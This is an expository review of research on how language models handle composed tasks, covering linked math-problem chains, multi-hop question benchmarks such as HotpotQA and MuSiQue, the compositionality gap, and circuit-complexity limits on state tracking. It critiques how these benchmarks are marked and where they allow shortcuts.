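Given 128 attempts at each pair, R1-Qwen-7B got both answers right in at least one response for only 32.4% of pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same model solved 86.8% of MATH500 problems singly, with 10,240 tokens for each, which implies a product baseline of about 75% for a single attempt at a pair. The token limit shared by the two problems may explain part of this gap, but probably not all. Even when the second problem had its own allowance and the model had up to four tries, it solved that problem in only 61.6% of pairs. The prompts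 also left out the models' usual chat formatting, and the study extracted single and paired answers by different rules. With so many possible causes, the low scores are weak evidence about how well the model combines problems.

In the same study, four DeepSeek models tried the second problem with different information about the first. They solved it in 36.2% of cases with no information, 57.2% with the first answer, and 58.3% with the first answer and its reasoning. The second problem doesn't depend on the first answer, so something else must account for the 21-point gain, such as the different instructions in the prompts, which Liu and colleagues point out. In a chained test, the same gain would look like proof that the models had used the intermediate answer.

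They also show how marking can make unrelated problems appear to depend on each other when a model has several attempts. If a model solves each of two problems half the time and has K attempts at the pair, the chance that at least one response gets both right is

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5)^K.

If each problem has a 50% chance of being solved in each attempt, the chance that at least one of two responses solves both is about 44%. The chance that each problem has a correct answer somewhere in the two responses is (1 − 0.5²)², or about 56%. Answers from different responses can be combined because neither problem affects the other, so a rule that requires both in the same response discards some correct answers.

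### Problems linked by their answers

*R-HORIZON* (2025) turns lists of mathematics problems into chains. The procedure is short:

1. Keep only problems that contain a whole number and have a whole-number answer.
2. Ask a language model which numbers in each problem are essential, meaning that nobody could solve the problem without them.
3. Choose an essential number m in the next problem and replace it with a variable v.
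4. Add the statement v = (previous answer) + (m − a), where a is the correct answer to the previous problem. The prompt shows only the value of m − a.
5. Repeat for each further problem.

A response counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. The paper compares the results with the product baseline. The last column below gives a rougher version of that baseline, the average single-problem score raised to the relevant power.

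| Model and test | One problem | Linked problems | Rough baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, five from AIME25 | 87.3% | 24.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, five from AIME25 | 92.3% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, five from AIME24 | 93.7% | 69.2% | 72% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, eight from MATH500 | 93.6% | 11.8% | 59% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, sixteen from MATH500 | 93.6% | 0% | 35% |

About 36 points of DeepSeek-R1's 63-point fall come from requiring five correct answers instead of one. The remaining 26 or so are a real shortfall. A model that solved each problem 75.5% of the time would get all five right in 24.6% of attempts, as DeepSeek-R1 did, so the shortfall is equivalent to losing about 12 points per problem.

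These figures are not comparable with those from Pan and colleagues, because the marking is different and the model apparently is too. *R-HORIZON* used the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which solved 87.3% of single AIME25 problems, while the model that Pan and colleagues tested solved 68.8%.

The two Qwen3 results are harder to explain, because linking alone can't produce such a large difference between them. The model did almost equally well on single problems from 2024 and 2025, and the same procedure linked both sets. Yet its score on five linked problems came within three points of the rough baseline for 2024 and fell 38 points short of it for 2025.

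To isolate the effect of the links, the experimenters gave R1-Qwen-7B the same kind of MATH500 lists without dependencies. The model scored below the product baseline on unlinked lists, and much lower still on linked ones. This is the most informative comparison in the paper because it separates the effect of doing several problems in one response from the additional effect of linking them. Because the marking is all-or-nothing, the additional drop can't come simply from one mistake spoiling the next answer. But the result covers only one small model on one benchmark, and the links also add text and notation to the prompt.

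The errors suggest that workload matters more than the links between problems. Most were ordinary mistakes within a single problem, and these increased quickly as the chains grew. It remained relatively rare for a model to solve the earlier problems but miscalculate the linking number. Models also often stopped before the end of the list, as DeepSeek-R1 did on unrelated problems. When they checked their work, they mostly checked the current problem, and in more than half of the problems they never checked an earlier one.

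The benchmark's code problems are listed together without links, because a program has to run before it produces an answer that a later problem could use. The paper nonetheless presents its benchmark as a test of interdependent problems. Scores fell more steeply on the code problems than on the mathematics problems, which is further evidence that a steep fall doesn't require dependence between the problems.

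The models in this benchmark date from 2025 or earlier. The newest model in these studies is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model that Zhang and colleagues tested on unrelated pairs. Its effort differed from the expected sum by 34%, about the same as for R1-Qwen-7B, although estimates of effort are less reliable for commercial models because not all of their reasoning is visible. None of these scores is a good guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

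### A link that restores the original number

A printed example in *R-HORIZON* links four competition problems:

| Problem | Number supplied by the link | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| For how many stacks of up to 2,024 tokens can Bob force a win? | none | 809 |
| How long does Aya's walk take at a new speed, if it takes v hours at the old one? | 809 − 805 = 4 | 204 |
| What is the smallest sphere that holds every box with surface area v and volume 23? | 204 − 150 = 54 | 721 |
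| What is the remainder of a product involving ω, a 13th root of unity other than v? | 721 − 720 = 1 | 321 |

In the first problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. Bob can force a win when the size of the stack leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. There are 404 stacks with remainder 0 and 405 with remainder 2, for a total of 809. The link to the next problem subtracts 805 from this answer to give 4, the number of hours Aya's walk takes.

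The four hours match the original problem because the formula v = x + (m − a) always gives m when x is the correct answer a. After each correct step, the solver therefore faces the original problem, with the same numbers and the same answer. A model that remembers the answer 204 from its training data can give it without solving the token game, and the examiner will mark it correct.

The links also let a solver work backwards from a later problem to an earlier answer. The last problem concerns a 13th root of unity that is not equal to v. A solver who has met such problems will guess that the excluded value is 1, the obvious root. The prompt defines v as the third answer minus 720, so this guess gives 721 as the third answer, and the solver can skip the problem about boxes and spheres. In the same way, anyone who remembers that Aya's walk took four hours can add 805 to 4 to get the answer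 to the token game.

This bears on the paper's finding that R1 models got the last problem right far more often than they got every problem right, with the difference growing as the list got longer. In a proper chain, models should seldom get the last problem right after missing an earlier one, because a wrong answer puts a wrong number into the next problem. The paper suggests contamination, meaning that the models had seen the problems during training. That explanation works only because the links restore the original numbers. With new numbers, a remembered answer would usually be wrong. Models could also get the last problem right by guessing the missing number, as with the root of unity, so the finding doesn't prove that they had memorised anything.

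Memorization might also help explain the two Qwen3 results, since the 2024 problems had been public for a year longer than the 2025 ones. This is only a guess, and the almost equal scores on single problems don't support it.

### An earlier test with new answers

Hosseini and colleagues had already avoided this flaw in 2024 with Compositional GSM, a set of 1,200 linked pairs of school arithmetic problems. In the first question of one pair, a third of 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The number of female Scottish unicorns, six, becomes X in the second question, which is about lockers. Peter's locker is X cubic inches, a quarter the size of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

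The number 6 was not in the original locker question. Hosseini and colleagues chose each substitution to give the second question a new answer, so a model that repeats a remembered answer to the old question will be wrong. They calculated the new answer by running a modified program. They also had two models attempt each new question 16 times and checked by hand any question on which fewer than four attempts agreed with the program.

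Their product baseline uses success rates on the modified second questions, so an unfamiliar number can't create a gap by itself. These are the shortfalls from the baseline, in percentage points, for four families of models:

| Larger or more expensive model | Shortfall | Smaller or cheaper model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
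| Llama 3 70B | 4.9 | Llama 3 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18.0 | Gemma 2 9B | 37.3 |

GPT-4o had almost no shortfall even in 2024, while several cheaper models that scored nearly as well on single problems had large shortfalls. Specialised mathematics training did not remove the difference. Qwen2.5-Math fell 21.9 points short with 7 billion parameters and 2.6 points short with 72 billion.

Some models did worse on the first question simply because a second one followed it, even though the first doesn't depend on the second, so part of the shortfall was unrelated to the link. These models skipped a step or overlooked a phrase such as "per month". Pan and colleagues later measured the same effect with lists of unrelated questions. The link also reduced performance, as the opening section described, so both effects can occur in the same test.

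Writing solutions as programs instead of prose helped the smaller models most. Mistral 7B's score on linked pairs rose by 149% relative to its score in prose, while Llama 3 70B's rose by only 2%. In the programs, one line passes the first function's result to the second, so the model doesn't have to carry the number over itself. But the computer also does the arithmetic, so not having to carry the number over may not account for the whole gain.

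### Training on linked problems

If models do badly on linked problems because they were trained mostly on single ones, training on linked problems should help. *R-HORIZON* tested this with reinforcement learning on R1-Qwen-7B. The default setup rewarded the model whenever its last answer was right, while another version rewarded it only when every answer was right.

| Training of R1-Qwen-7B | One AIME24 problem | Two linked AIME24 problems | Square of the single score |
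|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.3% | 16.4% | 23% |
| Single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 34% |
| Linked pairs, reward for the last answer | 65.4% | 34.1% | 43% |
| Linked pairs, reward for both answers | 64.6% | 38.8% | 42% |

Training on single problems raised the single-problem score by almost ten points but did not change the score on linked pairs. Training on linked pairs improved both scores. The version that rewarded both answers brought the score on linked pairs close to the rough baseline. It may have worked better because models often got the last answer right after earlier errors, so that answer alone does not reliably show that a model followed the chain.

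The effect was larger on longer lists. The untrained model solved 11.8% of lists of eight linked MATH500 problems, the model trained on single problems solved 8.4%, and the model trained on chains of four solved 50.6%.

The benefit for ordinary problems was less consistent. The paper emphasises that training on linked pairs raised scores on single AIME24 problems by 7.5 points more than training on single problems did, but the average difference over four benchmarks was only 1.8 points. Training on chains of four gave an average of 73.7% on single problems, slightly below the 74.3% from training on single problems.

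None of the groups trained on unlinked lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether the links helped or whether the model just needed practice at answering several problems in one response. The results are compatible with the second explanation, because after training on linked problems the model wrote shorter responses and spread its tokens more evenly, which should help on an unlinked list too. In one published example with four problems, the model trained on single problems solved the first, used almost 11,000 tokens on the second after losing track of the four hours, guessed 100, and never reached the fourth. The model trained on linked problems solved all four in about 9,300 tokens.

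Training on unrelated pairs can also help. Zhang and colleagues sampled several correct solutions to each of two unrelated questions and to the pair. They kept one solution of each kind, choosing the three so that the length of the pair's solution was as close as possible to the combined length of the other two. Four models trained on these solutions improved by 3.2 to 5.0 points on average across six benchmarks of ordinary problems. They scored 1.2 to 3.1 points higher than models trained on randomly chosen correct solutions to the same questions and pairs. Part of the benefit may have come from brevity, because the selection may have favoured short solutions, which leave less room for a mismatch in length. The questions in each pair were not linked, so a model can get better at ordinary problems by training on composite tasks that don't require it to pass an answer from one problem to another.

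Training matters in a different way when the parts act on the same thing. In the study introduced in the opening section, He and colleagues trained models on data structures with 5 to 10 items or operations and tested them on up to 30. The tasks were of three kinds: repeating one operation, switching between insertion and deletion, and building a structure from branches that later merge. Training on separate operations helped least with merging branches. The model stayed almost perfect on the separate operations, but its score on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Training on whole tasks worked much better, though those results also declined sharply with length.

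He and colleagues explain the difference partly by the states that a model meets in training. A model that practises one insertion at a time always starts from a list or tree supplied by the experimenter. A model trained on sequences has to continue from whatever its own earlier steps produced, including arrangements that the single-operation training may never have contained. The model trained on sequences also had more practice at individual operations, which could be a simpler cause of the difference. Both groups had the same number of training steps, but each sequence contained several operations.

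## Two-step questions: when the second step does not need the first

In the linked competition problems, a solver could sometimes guess a missing number and skip the problem that should have supplied it. Two-step questions about facts have the same weakness. Such a question, which researchers call multi-hop, describes something indirectly and then asks about it, as in "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The solver is meant to identify the first president, Sam Nujoma, and then look up his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. Whether the solver needs the first step depends on what other clues are available.

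### One paragraph can be enough

HotpotQA, a 2018 collection of about 113,000 questions, became a popular test of this kind of reasoning. In one common version, the solver receives a question and ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two of which contain the facts it is supposed to combine. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) recounts how two research groups showed in 2019 that models could find many of the answers while reading each paragraph separately. These models took a possible answer from each paragraph and kept the most promising one, so they never combined two facts.

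Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, explain how a solver can answer a two-step question without doing the first step. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended first step is to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut. But the paragraphs supplied with the question mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel, so a solver can name that novel without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. If the paragraphs described three such people, the same question would require both steps. The wording of a question alone therefore can't show that it requires both steps.

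### Splitting the supporting facts

The 2019 results showed that a model could skip a step, but not how much ordinary models relied on doing so. Trivedi and colleagues' 2020 test measures this by never letting the model see all the supporting facts together. Their example asks which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. The test has four steps:

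1. Remove the first supporting fact and run the model on everything else.
2. Restore it, remove the second supporting fact and run the model again.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model gave with more confidence.
4. If that answer is correct, count the question as one the model can answer by "disconnected reasoning".

Without the Cold War paragraph, a model can still answer "India" if only one of the remaining paragraphs mentions a country becoming independent. A question with n supporting facts can be split in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways, or seven for four facts. The test counts the question if any split produces the right answer.

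XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored an F1 of 71.9 out of 100 on HotpotQA. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, so "President Barack Obama" scores 80 when the expected answer is "Barack Obama". Only 17.5 of XLNet's points depended on combining facts, about the same as for a much simpler network. On a stricter measure, which also required models to identify the supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the simpler network by 14 points, but only 3 of those points came from combining facts.

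The test can overstate how much a model relies on disconnected reasoning. A model that succeeds when the facts are split may still connect them when it has both. A model that has memorised when the Cold War began can also make the intended connection after the experimenter removes the paragraph giving that date. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test would wrongly count this as disconnected reasoning. The objection matters more for recent models, which have memorised far more facts than XLNet had.

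### Building questions that need every step

For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues built a new set of questions instead of repairing an old one. They start by supposing that a model answers each step correctly with probability p when it has the earlier answers, and with probability r when it doesn't. Working through all k steps then succeeds with probability at most p^k, while skipping to the last step succeeds with probability r. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, working through the steps is better for two steps (0.81) but worse for four (0.66). Adding steps lowers p^k but not r, so the test-setter has to keep r below p^k to prevent the shortcut from being the better strategy.

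"MuSiQue: Multihop Questions via Single-hop Question Composition" describes a test built from single questions in five existing collections. The researchers paired two questions when the answer to one appeared in the other. They then deleted that answer from the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained models with the relevant paragraph and nine others. If the models could usually still find the answer, the researchers rejected the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this check. The researchers also rejected first questions that models could answer without any paragraph. Workers then turned the remaining combinations into about 25,000 questions with two to four steps, each accompanied by 20 paragraphs.

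One four-step question asks for the year in which Napoleon occupied a city, identified only as the place of death of a woman whose daughter introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The solver identifies Marie Antoinette, then her mother, Maria Theresa, then Vienna, and finally the year, 1805. Other questions branch, such as one that asks when the establishment that McDonaldization is named after first opened in the country where Horndean is located. The solver can identify McDonald's and England in either order before finding the date, 1974. MuSiQue counts this as a three-step question, but the longest chain of dependent steps has only two.

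The filters made the shortcuts much less useful, while people lost only a few points:

| F1 score | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model trained on split facts | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 4.6 |

The best model with access to everything scored 49.8 on MuSiQue. The score for split facts was 37.8, about three-quarters of that, so the filters did not remove every shortcut. When Trivedi and colleagues reran the filter on the finished validation questions, 79% of the second questions passed.

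They also tested what each precaution contributed. Without the filter for disconnected pairs, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2 instead of 32.0. Separating the training and test questions mattered even more. With an ordinary random split, which can put the same single questions and answers in both sets, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1. A model could often answer without seeing the question, scoring 69.5 from the paragraphs alone.

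The scores for different numbers of steps fit the calculation about p and r. A model that explicitly answered one sub-question at a time scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. A model that answered in one go scored about 42 on all three. A model that skips to the last step would produce this flat pattern, though the three groups of questions may also differ in other ways.

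Researchers still use MuSiQue. *Compositional Self-Improvement* trains models on its questions and evaluates them on 2,417 others. It excludes 22 questions from training because each matched a test question or part of one.

### Joining common sense to arithmetic

A model may also fail a two-step question because it doesn't know one of the facts. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2023 to exclude such failures. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that subtracts the percentage of joined questions a model solves from the percentage for which it solves both steps separately. This gap can be negative, because a model sometimes solves a joined question despite failing one of its steps separately.

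AgentCoMa, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, consists of 260 handwritten questions that each combine a commonsense choice with one arithmetic operation. One question describes a garage with 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. All electrical items must go in a weatherproof cabinet, and the solver must count them. In the commonsense part, the solver identifies the electrical items. The arithmetic part names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower, so the solver only has to find the total, which is 5. In the full question, the second step depends on the first, because the solver can't add up the right numbers without choosing the items.

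| % correct | Common sense | Arithmetic | Both, separately | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 61 models | above 85 | above 85 | nearly 75 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| SimpleRL 32B (trained for reasoning) | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| Non-expert people | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

The people did worse than the larger models on the separate steps but better than all 61 models on the joined questions. Different people answered the parts and the whole of each question, so the 78.9% isn't the rate at which individuals could solve both parts. That rate could be at most 84.4%, the score on the harder part, which would make the gap only 1.6 percentage points. The average gap was 29 points for the 16 models that the paper examines most closely.

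### Possible causes of the gap

The joined questions are longer than the commonsense ones, so Alazraki and colleagues added the unused numbers to the commonsense questions. The same 16 models' average score on these fell from 88% to 81%. The extra numbers therefore account for some of the loss, especially in smaller models, but not most of it.

The authors favor the explanation that models have seen few questions that mix the two kinds of reasoning. They measured how predictable each text was to a model, a rough indication of how similar the text is to the training data. The joined questions were less predictable than either part. They also examined which neurons (the units of a network) contributed to the answers in two small models. The neurons for joined questions overlapped with those for arithmetic by 39% in one model and 54% in the other, but with those for common sense by only 3% and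 10%. This suggests that the models treated a joined question as an arithmetic problem and neglected the common-sense choice.

One of the printed errors fits this account. A fitness app awards a medal for each event with at least 20 active athletes. When asked only which events qualified, Llama 3.3 70B correctly excluded basketball, which has ten players on the court. When given the joined question, it counted four basketball games and answered seven medals instead of three.

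The evidence on causes is still limited. The neuron analysis covers two models and shows only a correlation. A third analysis found that Llama 3.1 8B paid less attention to the text of joined questions (70.8%) than to the text of their parts (71.5% and 72.2%), but this difference is too small to explain a loss of 35 points. Prompting models to ask and answer their own follow-up questions, a method from Press and colleagues, reduced the average gap only from 29 to 27 points, so telling a model to look for steps apparently isn't enough.

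Some of the low scores may also come from the 2,048-token output limit cutting off models that reason at length. OpenThinker2 32B, a reasoning model, scored only 71.1% on the single arithmetic steps, below several models a tenth of its size, and 15.0% on the joined questions. But the limit can't explain the whole gap, because models that don't reason at length show a gap too.

The gap varies among commercial models. On an early set of 60 questions, GPT-4o scored 72% and 76% on the separate steps and 68% on the joined questions, so its gap was at most four points. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 92% and 94% on the separate steps and 71% on the joined questions, so its gap was at least 15 points. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

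### Two steps of the same kind

Alazraki and colleagues ran the same 16 models on two older tests whose questions also have exactly two steps. Bamboogle, from Press and colleagues, combines two facts, as in "What is the capital of the second largest country in Africa by area?" MultiArith combines two arithmetic operations. In one question, a waiter with 19 customers loses 14 and gains 36.

On Bamboogle, the models solved both steps separately in 53% of cases on average and the combined question in 52%. On MultiArith, they got nearly everything right, and the average gap between the two scores was below one point. When models failed a Bamboogle question, they had missed at least one of the separate steps in over 80% of cases, whereas they had solved both steps separately in about three quarters of their failures on AgentCoMa.

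A question can therefore be easy even when its second step needs the result of the first. Even a model with three billion parameters almost always gets (19 − 14) + 36 right. Since all three tests have two steps, the number of steps can't explain why only AgentCoMa has a large gap. An unfamiliar mixture of steps is a plausible reason, but the tests also differ in age, wording and subject. MultiArith dates from 2015, so its questions, or many like them, may have been in the models' training data.

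Keeping to one kind of reasoning does not guarantee a small gap either. Several small models fell well short of the baseline on Hosseini and colleagues' linked school problems, which use only arithmetic. Those problems have more steps than MultiArith's, and solving one problem after another may itself have been unfamiliar to the models.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a case where unfamiliarity matters even though both steps are simple facts. It tests models on questions about 100,000 individuals, such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For people in a held-out group, the baseline models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly. Yet even when a model could name the friend and give that friend's birthday, it failed to combine the two. Missing facts can't explain this failure, and a two-step chain is the shortest a test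 can have.

### More facts, but hardly more depth

A model that answers a question correctly once may not do so reliably. To attribute failures to composition, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, count how often a model fails a combined question only after it has correctly answered several rewordings of each fact and each sub-question alone. They use 390 questions about the dates of historical events, sorted by "depth" from 2 to 11.

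| Combined questions failed (%), by "depth" | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| The same, trained on depths 2 and 4 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| The same, trained longer on all four depths | 0.0 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning at length | – | 28.6 | 18.8 | 23.1 |

The word "depth" is misleading here. In one question of depth 4, the solver must put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War in order. The solver can look up the four dates independently and then sort them. Other questions ask which of several events happened after a given event, or between two events, so the solver can check each candidate separately. Doubling the number of events doubles the lookups but adds little or nothing to the longest path, so by the definitions used here, these questions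 grow mainly in work. They show that a large compositionality gap can occur in a shallow task.

The jump between the first two columns is also hard to interpret because the type of question changes. All the depth-2 questions ask about pairs of events more than 50 years apart, and none of the others do. At depth 4, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of questions about events after a given date and 92.9% of questions about ranking, so the type of question matters at least as much as the number of facts.

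The paper's main result is that models with equally reliable knowledge can differ by 47 percentage points in how often they fail to combine it. At depth 2, Qwen3-8B failed no questions and DeepHermes-3 failed 47.4%, but the second figure is based on only 19 questions. The difference was much smaller, though still clear, on a larger set of 360 short combinations, where the same two models failed 0% and 16.4%.

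The marking also has problems. Yu and colleagues compared their automatic judge with a human on 225 answers, chosen to include many difficult cases. The judge accepted only 57% of the answers that the human considered correct, so the team treats its failure rates as upper limits. Some questions also seem faulty. One printed example asks which of four events fell between the end of the First World War and the moon landing. The rules for this type of question allow only one right choice, but both the discovery of penicillin and the Cuban Missile Crisis qualify.

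Training greatly reduced failures at the depths it covered and helped much less at others. Yu and colleagues conclude that models learn to combine facts at the depths they are trained on. However, the training sets contained 120, 210 or 300 questions, exactly the numbers of benchmark questions at those depths, so the models may have been tested on the same questions they were trained on. If so, memorisation would be a simpler explanation for much of the improvement.

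The most informative comparison is between short and long reasoning. Under the standard prompt, which allowed one to four sentences of reasoning, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 56.8% at depth 4 to 92.3% at depth 8. When the model could reason for up to 16,000 tokens, the rate no longer rose with the number of facts, though few questions remained at the larger sizes. This is what one would expect if the extra facts mainly add work, since a model with enough tokens can look up the dates one by one. The failure rate on ranking, the hardest type under the standard prompt, fell to 4%.

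## Tracking a changing state: when the order of steps matters

In the two-step questions, looking up one fact doesn't change the others. A state-tracking task instead consists of a starting situation, a list of changes, and a question about the final situation. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a list of swaps (balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and so on) followed by the question of where ball 5 ends up.

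Every change in such a task reads and rewrites the same state, so the task is interacting by the definitions used here. Step 50 often doesn't need the result of step 49, though it seems to, so the task is not necessarily deep. How far a solver can shorten the work depends on the kind of change, as the next four tasks show, each harder to shorten than the last.

### Adding to a total

The minute hand of a clock starts at 0 and moves forward 50, 25 and then 40 minutes. It lands on 50, then 15, then 55. Each move starts where the previous one ended, but the hand would end at 55 in any order, because its final position depends only on the sum of the moves (115 − 60 = 55).

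Three people could therefore split 300 such moves evenly, and each could total their share without knowing where the hand was when it began. Someone would then add the three subtotals. The moves share a state, but no move changes what another contributes, so the task is almost as easy to divide as a juxtaposed one.

### Shuffling three objects

Order matters when the changes are shuffles. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in reverse order gives ACB and then CAB. Knowing how many times each swap occurred is therefore not enough to work out the result.

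Counting still works if the solver counts the right things. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, make the argument using the symmetries of a triangle, but it also works with letters. Suppose a flip swaps the letters in places 2 and 3, and a rotation moves every letter one place to the right or left, wrapping the end letter around to the other side. Swapping places 1 and 2 is then the same as a flip followed by a rotation to the right (ABC → ACB → BAC).

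A flip followed by a right rotation has the same effect as a left rotation followed by a flip. The solver can therefore move every flip to the end of the sequence, as long as each rotation that had an odd number of flips before it changes direction. The procedure is:

1. For each rotation, count the flips before it, and reverse the rotation if the count is odd.
2. Add up the rotations, with right as +1 and left as −1, and keep the remainder after division by 3.
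3. Apply that rotation, then one flip if the total number of flips is odd.

Swapping 1–2 and then 2–3 is flip, right, flip. One flip comes before the rotation, so it becomes a left rotation. The two flips cancel, and the result is BCA, as before. The reverse order is flip, flip, right. The rotation keeps its direction, and the result is CAB.

This takes only two rounds of counting, however long the sequence is. The flips affect the rotations, but the rotations never affect the flips, so the procedure turns an interacting task into a chained one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that change state with each input. Many automata, called solvable, break down into a chain of counters and memory cells connected in one direction. The number of links in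 the chain depends on the number of states, not the number of inputs.

### Shuffling five objects

Shuffles of four objects also break down in this way, but shuffles of five don't. No chain of counters can reproduce them. A different shortcut still works, because a solver can combine neighbouring shuffles without knowing the arrangement they act on. With three letters, for example, "swap 1–2, then swap 2–3" always amounts to "move the first letter to the end". For eight shuffles, a to h, the solver needs three rounds:

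- Round 1: combine a with b, c with d, e with f, and g with h.
- Round 2: combine ab with cd, and ef with gh.
- Round 3: combine abcd with efgh.

Combining n shuffles in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, which is 7 for a hundred shuffles and 20 for a million. Adding numbers in pairs works the same way, except that the numbers can be added in any order, while the shuffles have to stay in sequence. Changing how the shuffles are grouped is enough to save most of the rounds.

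The method works for any automaton. The solver lists where each state goes in one turn and then combines the lists. For the interacting three-value machine in the opening section, each list has 80 entries, and three rounds of combining cover all seven turns, while following the rules one at a time takes 21 steps in a row. The shortcut reduces depth but adds work, since the solver has to track 80 states instead of one.

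### Repeating Rule 110

Rule 110 acts on a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. With zeros beyond the edges, 0001 becomes 0011, then 0111, then 1101.

Combining lists is practical here only for short rows, because each extra cell doubles the number of possible states. A row of 24 cells has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* that nobody knows an efficient general shortcut for Rule 110, and that predicting it is P-complete. A fast parallel method for Rule 110 would therefore yield one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps.

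Every step in this task applies the same rule, and swapping two steps changes nothing, so the order of the steps can't be what makes the task deep.

| Task | Does the order of steps matter? | Rounds for n steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adding to a total | No | A fixed number, if one round can count any number of inputs |
| Shuffling three objects | Yes | A fixed number, on the same condition |
| Shuffling five objects | Yes | About log₂ n |
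| Repeating Rule 110 | Every step is the same | No efficient general shortcut known |

The depth of a task depends on what counts as a single step, which is why the first two rows include a condition. Adding in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, while a solver that can count everything at once needs only one.

### TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists make this precise with circuits, which are fixed networks of simple gates. They measure a circuit's depth in gates, and the total number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length n of the input. They then sort problems by the circuits that can solve them:

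- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to log n.
- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve for every n. Their gates can take any number of inputs and check whether at least k of them are 1, so they can count.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Adding to a total and shuffling three objects are in TC0. Shuffling five objects is in NC1, and David Barrington proved in 1986 that it is as hard as any problem in that class, because every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a five-object shuffle. If some circuit of fixed depth could track five objects, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists believe the classes differ, and the papers discussed here assume this without proof.

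A transformer resembles a TC0 circuit because one layer of attention can draw on every earlier position at once. Merrill and colleagues build on earlier work showing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can track five objects through sequences of every length. Merrill and colleagues prove the same for S4 and Mamba, two designs that keep a running memory and that many people expected to do better.

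Shared, changing state is neither necessary nor sufficient for a task to exceed these limits. Two results show that it isn't necessary, assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1. Yehudai and colleagues show that a fixed number of layers can't answer all of their tree-shaped questions, because evaluating logical formulas is a special case. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows the same for following one of two chains of links to its end.

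Other limits depend on different assumptions. Even a transformer whose number of layers grows with log n can't solve P-complete problems such as Rule 110 unless NC = P, which would mean that every problem with an efficient sequential solution also has a fast parallel one. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a limit for deciding whether two points in a network are connected, which relies on a conjecture about how many rounds of communication parallel machines need.

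Anyone who relies on these assumptions should check their current status. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, November 2026) discusses AI proofs of two results that specialists had considered far out of reach: VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and the exact exponent for matrix multiplication. Neither result settles TC0 ≠ NC1 or NC ≠ P.

### Limits at realistic lengths

These limits concern inputs of unlimited length, but a real model only has to handle inputs up to some maximum. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to follow any given automaton through n inputs, so 32 layers, as in some small open models, can handle 64 inputs, and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which seems to ignore the rounding.) A large model could therefore track five objects through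 a very long text in one pass, if training led it to the right weights.

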